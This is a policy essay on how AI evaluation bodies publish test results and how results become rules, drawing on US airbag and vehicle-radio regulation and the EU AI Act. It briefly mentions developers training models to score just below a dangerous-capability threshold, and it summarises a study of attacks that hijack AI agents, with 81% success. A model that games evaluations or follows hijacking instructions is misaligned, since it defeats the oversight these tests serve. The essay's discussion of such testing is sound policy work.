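| Dangerous knowledge | The laboratory steps that the model supplied | The subject, and how experts judged the answers |
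| Questions | Those still in use | How many there are, a few examples, and old sets after retirement |
| Pass criterion | The exact tasks behind a threshold for dangerous ability | The ability that the threshold stands for, in plain words |
| Software flaws | The details, until the owner has fixed them | How many the testers found, and the dates of each report and repair |
| Decision | Intelligence about particular attackers | What the agency decided, and who decided it |

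If an agency publishes an exact threshold, a developer could train a model to score just below it. The agency can avoid this by publishing a description instead, such as "can break into a typical company network without human help", and keeping the test tasks secret.

Publishing a result can sometimes be dangerous. If an institute announces that one model is much better than the others at designing a poison, it tells criminals which one to use. With a closed model, the institute can wait for the developer to strengthen the safeguards before publishing, just as security researchers commonly give software owners 90 days to fix a flaw. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies, so waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare, for example by warning the companies that sell the ingredients. After that the institute should probably publish, because buyers and other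 governments also need to know.

If an institute publishes only reassuring results, readers will soon treat a missing report as bad news. It could avoid this by announcing each test when it begins and publishing a short report on a fixed date, whatever the result. Once a year it should also state how many tests it ran and how many it published. If it ran 40 and published 12, it should tell readers about the other 28, even if it can give only their subjects and the reasons for withholding them.

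### A minimum publication list

A public testbed should publish at least the following for every test:

1. The question, and the decision that the answer was meant to inform.
2. The exact version of the product, and which safeguards were on.
3. The method, in enough detail for a competent outsider to run a similar test, with a note of what the testers kept back and why.
4. The number of separate tasks, and of attempts at each.
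5. The pass criterion, the testers' prediction, and the date when they fixed both.
6. The result, good or bad, with its margin of error and any departures from the plan.
7. How the testers got access, who paid, and who could change the report.
8. What the agency decided, what the developer changed, and when the result expires.

Testers can write the first five items before the test begins, so the list adds little work. All eight could fit on two pages for readers who need only a summary.

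The US AI Safety Institute's January 2025 study of attacks that hijack AI agents is a good one to try the list on.

| Item | How the hijacking study does |
|---|---|
| Question and decision | It has a clear question but no decision to inform, because it was research on test methods |
| Product | Named: an agent based on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model already on public sale |
| Method | Good: a public test set, with new attacks that the staff developed on some tasks and tried on others |
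| Attempts | Good: it compares a single attempt with 25 attempts at each attack |
| Pass criterion | None |
| Result | Good: the new attacks worked in 81% of trials, against 11% for the old ones |
| Independence | Partial: the public knew that the institute had a testing agreement with Anthropic, but not its full terms |
| What followed | No report of what Anthropic changed, and no expiry date |

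The study gives other testers what they need to repeat it, but it would be less useful to a benefits office deciding whether to let an agent read applicants' letters. The office would not know whether 81% was worse than Anthropic or the institute expected, what rate either would accept, or whether the next version of the model resists the same attacks.

The lack of a pass criterion is understandable in a study of methods, but a follow-up would have been easier to provide. The institute could have rerun the same attacks on Anthropic's next model and added the new rate to the same page, without revealing anything else it had not already published.

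## Turning results into rules

Regulators can take years to write a rule even when they have good results. The US Department of Transportation first proposed in 1969 that cars should protect people who did not fasten their seatbelts, and the dispute lasted until Congress required airbags in 1991. During that time, the department planned a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars, dropped it in favor of a rule, repealed the rule, and lost a Supreme Court case over the repeal.

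### The airbag demonstration

The department's original rule, Standard 208 of 1967, required seatbelts, but most people did not wear them. Regulators turned to passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant. Carmakers could use airbags or automatic seatbelts, which stay fastened to the door and close around the occupant. For a while they could also fit an ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the people in front buckled up. Drivers hated the interlock, and in 1974 Congress banned the requirement and gave itself the power to veto any future rule that required more than seatbelts.

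That episode weighed heavily on William Coleman, the transportation secretary in 1976. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) describes the advice he received. Albaum had sat on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which campaigned for airbags, but the book also gives the carmakers' case in detail. In April, James Gregory, the head of NHTSA, recommended requiring passive restraints. He called the field data the proposal's "Achilles heel" because airbags had inflated in only 89 crashes, four of them fatal. But a larger field test would cost $50 million and take years, and Gregory thought the existing evidence was good enough.

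In December, a month after President Ford lost the election, Coleman chose a demonstration instead. He had concluded that passive restraints worked, were affordable and could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, but he expected the public to reject them. He told Time magazine that airbags "cannot be imposed instantly on people".

The department announced agreements with four carmakers on January 18, 1977, two days before the administration left office. Ford promised 140,000 cars with driver airbags, and General Motors promised the capacity to build 300,000 cars with airbags. Volkswagen would supply at least 125,000 cars with automatic belts, including some it had already sold, and Mercedes-Benz would supply 2,250 cars with driver airbags. The carmakers insisted on a clause that would end the agreements if the department proposed a new rule on passive restraints.

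Brock Adams, the next secretary, proposed one in March. He objected that the demonstration would put off a decision for five to eight years, while cars were getting smaller and offering less protection. In June 1977 he issued a rule requiring passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984.

### Whether Coleman meant to learn or to delay

There was still plenty to learn. That June, the U.S. Department of Transportation (1976) issued a notice listing five options, including a federal field test whose data would help officials decide later whether to require passive restraints. Several outside researchers also wanted more evidence, and the demonstration would have supplied a lot of it. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Background Manual On The Occupant Restraint Issue* (1978), nearly 12,000 airbag cars had covered more than half a billion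 miles by March 1978, and their airbags had inflated in 185 reported crashes. At that rate, 500,000 airbag cars each driving 10,000 miles a year would have had up to 1,850 such crashes a year, ten times the total as of March 1978.

The demonstration might have revealed important facts about airbags. In 1984 NHTSA assumed that airbags alone would cut front-seat deaths by 20% to 40%, but in 2001 it estimated that they had cut driver deaths by 14%. Adams also assumed in his rule that airbags themselves would cause only minor or moderate injuries, but until the late 1990s passenger airbags killed more children than they saved. Nobody can know whether the demonstration would have revealed this in time.

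The demonstration can be read as a delay because Coleman did not claim to need the evidence. At his news conference he said, "I am convinced that the airbag technically does work". The carmakers, who opposed a mandate, liked the idea of a demonstration and negotiated a way out of it. Albaum describes agreements that covered prices, advertising and crash reports, but mentions no result that would have led to a mandate and no date for deciding on one.

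Coleman's own explanation does not exactly fit either reading. He wanted to persuade people, which makes the program an exemplary demonstration. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (1979) also described it as a way to make the public more receptive to the devices.

It was unclear whether the public would accept airbags. General Motors had sold only 10,243 airbag cars between 1974 and 1976, although it could have built 100,000 a year. But an insurers' survey found that about 80% of people planning to buy a new car preferred protection that required no action from them, and GM's president later admitted that the company "didn't really push" airbags. A large sales trial could have helped settle the question if Coleman had said beforehand what level of sales or public support would be enough. He didn't, so the likely effect was delay, whatever he intended.

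### The repeal and the State Farm decision

Adams's rule never took effect. The Reagan administration reopened it in 1981 because carmakers were in financial trouble, and NHTSA repealed it that October. The agency's view of the technology was the same, but carmakers' plans had changed. In 1977 NHTSA had expected them to put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 they planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, and most owners would be able to unhook the belts and leave them that way. NHTSA said it could no longer predict that the rule, which would cost about $1 billion, would get more people to wear belts.

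State Farm and other insurers sued and won in June 1983. In the main holding of *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously faulted NHTSA for not discussing an airbags-only rule. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have stopped accepting them and required airbags, which it still considered effective.

The justices split five to four on the belts themselves. Surveys had found that people in cars with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as people with ordinary ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the cars also had interlocks and their buyers were not typical. The majority accepted that judging how far a field test applies elsewhere was the agency's job. But it said that discounting the surveys left NHTSA with no evidence either way, and that the agency had ignored an obvious difference between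 the belts. People must buckle an ordinary belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt keeps working until somebody unhooks it. The four dissenters thought NHTSA's explanation was adequate on this point.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that an agency may repeal a rule because it is seriously uncertain whether the rule will work. But the agency may not just cite "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain its evidence, connect that evidence to its choice, and generally say why it is acting before looking for more. An inconclusive trial therefore does not automatically justify repealing a rule, at least in American law. The court requires more explanation for repealing a rule than for never issuing one, however, so an agency that has not yet acted can wait much more easily.

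### The 1984 rule and the 1991 law

Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary who had to respond to the court, issued a rule requiring carmakers to put passive restraints in 10% of new cars from September 1986, 25% a year later, 40% the year after that, and all of them from September 1989. The requirement would stand unless, by April 1, 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed seatbelt laws that met the department's conditions, including a fine of at least $25. Dole rejected Ford's proposal for another demonstration, covering 5% of each company's new cars, because it would delay the benefits.

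The rule would take effect by default, so the carmakers had to act to avoid it, and they paid for a campaign for seatbelt laws. Supporters of airbags also backed such laws, but pushed for provisions that violated one of Dole's conditions, so that the laws would not count toward canceling the rule. New Jersey, for example, set a maximum fine of $20, and California's law would lapse if the department counted it. The threshold was never reached, and the rule stood. Meanwhile, seatbelt use in NHTSA's survey of 19 cities rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987.

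The rule also gave extra credit for cars that protected the driver with something other than an automatic belt. NHTSA later extended a credit for driver airbags until 1993, after Ford promised to install them in large numbers. News stories about people who had survived bad crashes then created demand for airbags, which advertising had failed to do. About 27% of new cars had driver airbags in the 1990 model year. The market was already moving toward airbags when Congress passed its airbag law in December 1991. Carmakers objected mainly to the principle of requiring a particular technology.

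Abeles (2004), in *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*, found that the cost of airbags fell dramatically as production grew, and that carmakers had sometimes deliberately overestimated it by assuming small production runs. Abeles recommends making requirements for new technology like this as flexible as possible and phasing them in. The thesis also concludes that the long fight over airbags produced compromises that were less cost-effective than other available rules.

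### The Ann Arbor pilot and the vehicle radio rule

Connected cars broadcast their position, speed and braking several times a second, so that a car can warn its driver about a vehicle that neither the driver nor a camera can see. In August 2012 the Department of Transportation and the University of Michigan began the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a trial in Ann Arbor with about 2,800 cars, trucks and buses, mostly driven by local volunteers. The department extended the trial after its first year. Most of the vehicles only sent messages, while a few hundred could also warn their drivers. The vehicles used dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a technology related to Wi-Fi, in a radio band that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had set aside in 1999.

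The trial showed that equipment from different manufacturers could exchange messages on real roads, though it also produced some false warnings that engineers still had to fix. The fleet was too small to show how many crashes the radios would prevent. If each vehicle drove 12,000 miles a year, the fleet would have had about 60 reported crashes at the ordinary American rate, and hardly any would have involved two vehicles with radios. NHTSA therefore used models to estimate the benefits. In 2014 it calculated that two types of warning could prevent between 25,000 and 592,000 crashes a year if every vehicle had them, a range that left much to judgment.

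In January 2017 NHTSA proposed to require DSRC radios in new cars and light trucks. FreightWaves' *NHTSA proposed rule aims to accelerate connected vehicle tech* reports that carmakers would have had to start installing the radios in 2021 and include them in every new vehicle by 2023. Carmakers could have used another technology, but only if it could communicate with DSRC.

NHTSA never issued the final rule. Meanwhile, engineers developed a rival system based on mobile phone technology, called C-V2X. In 2020 the FCC gave more than half of the band to other uses, such as Wi-Fi. It left 30 megahertz for transport and ordered that 20 of those move from DSRC to C-V2X, according to JD Supra's *NHTSA Withdraws Proposed Rule on Vehicle-To-Vehicle Communications*. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2023) withdrew the proposal that November, citing the new technology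 and the FCC's decision.

A rule that names one technical standard fails if the standard goes out of date or if somebody else controls something it depends on. NHTSA had both problems, the second because the FCC controlled the radio band. A rule issued in 2015 might have prevented crashes for years, but it might also have committed tens of millions of cars to a radio that the mobile industry was about to surpass, so these problems do not prove that the agency should have moved faster. This kind of lock-in follows when a sponsor settles on one design early.

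Vehicle radios are also a hard case for flexible rules. They can communicate with each other only if they use the same standard, so NHTSA could not have let each manufacturer choose its own. The agency could have put the safety requirements in the rule, such as which warnings a driver must get and how many seconds before a crash, and put the radio standard in an annex with a fixed review date. It would still have needed the FCC's written commitment to keep the band available until then.

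### What performance rules can miss

A performance rule sets a result that a product has to achieve, while a design rule specifies the equipment it must use. Adams's rule was a performance rule, because carmakers could use airbags, belts or anything else that protected crash-test dummies. This left room for better ideas but also let carmakers choose detachable belts. The crash test measured how well the belts protected dummies, not whether people would leave them attached.

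The test conditions also influenced airbag design. One test required a car to protect unbelted adult dummies in a 30-mph crash into a barrier. After children died, NHTSA accepted a different test so that carmakers could install less forceful airbags. The rule still let manufacturers choose an airbag's size and when it inflated, as NHTSA explained in a later notice.

Albaum concludes that nobody can prove performance rules are always better. They are usually a good default if the test measures what the public cares about. A performance rule for an AI agent that handles benefit claims could limit the share of eligible families the agent wrongly cuts off. A rule requiring a particular filter or a score on a named benchmark would be easier to check, but it would go out of date much faster. Design rules still make sense when nobody can measure the result in time. For example, an agency might require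 a log of everything the agent does, because it would need one to investigate a rare disaster.

### Dates and defaults

A rule-maker should decide four things before a test begins: which rule the result will inform, the date of the decision, what happens if the result is unclear, and how to express the requirement. Coleman settled none of these in public, while Dole settled all four, although she was setting a condition for canceling the rule, not testing the technology.

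The default matters most, because whoever benefits from it has no reason to help produce a clear answer. The default should also depend on how likely the rule is to work. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $100 million a year and would prevent $300 million of harm a year if it works, and none if it doesn't. A two-year trial would show whether it works. The table shows the expected gain over ten years, excluding the cost of the trial.

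| Policy | Rule has a 50% chance of working | Rule has a 90% chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| Impose the rule now and keep it | $500 million | $1,700 million |
| Wait for the trial, then impose the rule only if it works | $800 million | $1,440 million |
| Impose the rule now and repeal it after two years if it fails | $900 million | $1,780 million |

If officials already believe in the rule, as Coleman said he did, waiting for the evidence is the worst choice. If they think the rule is as likely to fail as to work, waiting is better than imposing a permanent rule. In both cases the best choice is to impose the rule and repeal it if it fails, provided that repeal is easy and officials can still learn from a trial once everyone has to comply. Neither condition is certain. A factory can't easily recover what it spent on new machines, and since the State Farm decision an American agency has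 to explain a repeal properly. An agency can make repeal easier by writing the condition for it into the original rule, as Dole did.

Dole's experience also shows a weakness in such conditions. Both sides could influence what the states did, so they fought over whether the laws would count. A condition should depend on measurements by a body that neither side controls.

Before the benefits agent's trial starts, a state could issue a rule requiring a caseworker's signature on every decision an agent makes until June 30, 2028. From that date, offices could use agents for simple renewals without a signature if the state auditor finds that the agents wrongly cut off no more than 4 in 100 eligible families. If the auditor's report is late or the result is unclear, the signature would stay mandatory and the auditor would report again within a year. This would give a company that wants to sell the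 agent a reason to supply the records.

### What a firm takes out of an EU sandbox

The EU's AI Act sets out what a firm gets when it leaves a regulatory sandbox, which is more than most pilots offer. The national authority must write an exit report on what the firm did, the results and the lessons. If the firm asks, the authority also gives it written proof of the activities it completed successfully.

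The firm can use both documents as evidence that its product complies with the Act. Market surveillance authorities inspect products already on sale, and notified bodies are outside organizations that certify some products before sale. These bodies must take the documents "positively into account" and speed up their work to a reasonable extent, but they do not have to accept the conclusions. Following a harmonized standard, meaning a technical standard the EU has formally recognized, gives a firm a stronger legal benefit, because the law then presumes that its product meets the requirements the standard covers.

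How much an exit report helps depends on who checks the product. A company selling an AI system for benefit decisions can normally assess the system itself, so the report is mainly useful if inspectors ask questions later. For AI in a medical device, a notified body (an outside certifier) may be able to skip work that the sandbox authority has already done. In either case, the report describes the version in the sandbox, so a substantially changed product needs a new assessment.

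Others may learn little from the report. The Commission can see it if confidentiality allows and the firm agrees, but it becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree. A sandbox authority that wanted to produce usable safety knowledge could ask each firm to agree to publication on admission, since a firm is unlikely to agree after a bad result.

The EU postponed several deadlines in 2026, mainly because the standards that firms need were not ready.

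| Requirement | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Each member state has at least one sandbox | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and public benefits | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety laws, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Lawmakers changed both the AI Act's date and its default when the technical work fell behind. The delay gives firms time to use a sandbox before the rules apply to them, but a firm that leaves one in early 2027 will have a report that is nearly a year old when it first needs it for its product. If the model has changed since then, the report will be much weaker evidence, so the authority and the firm should agree on which tests to repeat just before the deadline.

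### American and British test results in law

No American law requires a developer to pass a CAISI test before releasing a model, and the August 2026 framework is voluntary. The government can still act against particular models, as it did in June 2026 when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models with immediate effect. But it has published no rule on which test results would lead to controls or lift them, so developers don't know what results they need, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treated two companies alike.

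Test results have a clearer role when the government is the customer. April 2025 guidance from the White House budget office tells federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, including systems that help decide who gets benefits, before using it. Agencies have to show that the system works for their own purpose, so a CAISI result would be useful background but wouldn't replace their own testing. A senior official at each agency can waive the requirement, but the agency has to keep track of its waivers.

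Federal road safety policy has recently moved further from formal evaluation. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary program for evaluating automated vehicles, but withdrew it in 2026, citing its own reassessment, the public comments and progress on its other automated driving work. The program might have given regulators the records they need to write a rule later, although, because it was voluntary, it would not have decided which vehicles could operate.

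British test results have no legal force either, so a company can release a model even if the AI Security Institute has concerns about it. Ministers could cite the institute's findings in support of a new law, and regulators with their own powers, such as those for medicines or data protection, could ask it for advice. But a hospital or council choosing between suppliers usually cannot use the results because the institute does not publish most of them.

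Public purchasing could change this without a new AI law. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 already requires public buyers, where they can, to specify performance rather than design. A council buying an agent to read benefit claims could require a test, run within the past six months on the exact version it will receive, in which at most 10 of 1,000 new attacks succeeded. Until the supplier provides that result, the council would use the agent only to sort documents.

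The council should also accept an equivalent test from any competent laboratory that the supplier does not own. If only the institute's results counted, a small company would have to wait behind the largest developers to be tested, and the institute would in effect decide who could sell to the government. The institute can do more good by publishing its methods and checking a sample of other laboratories' tests.
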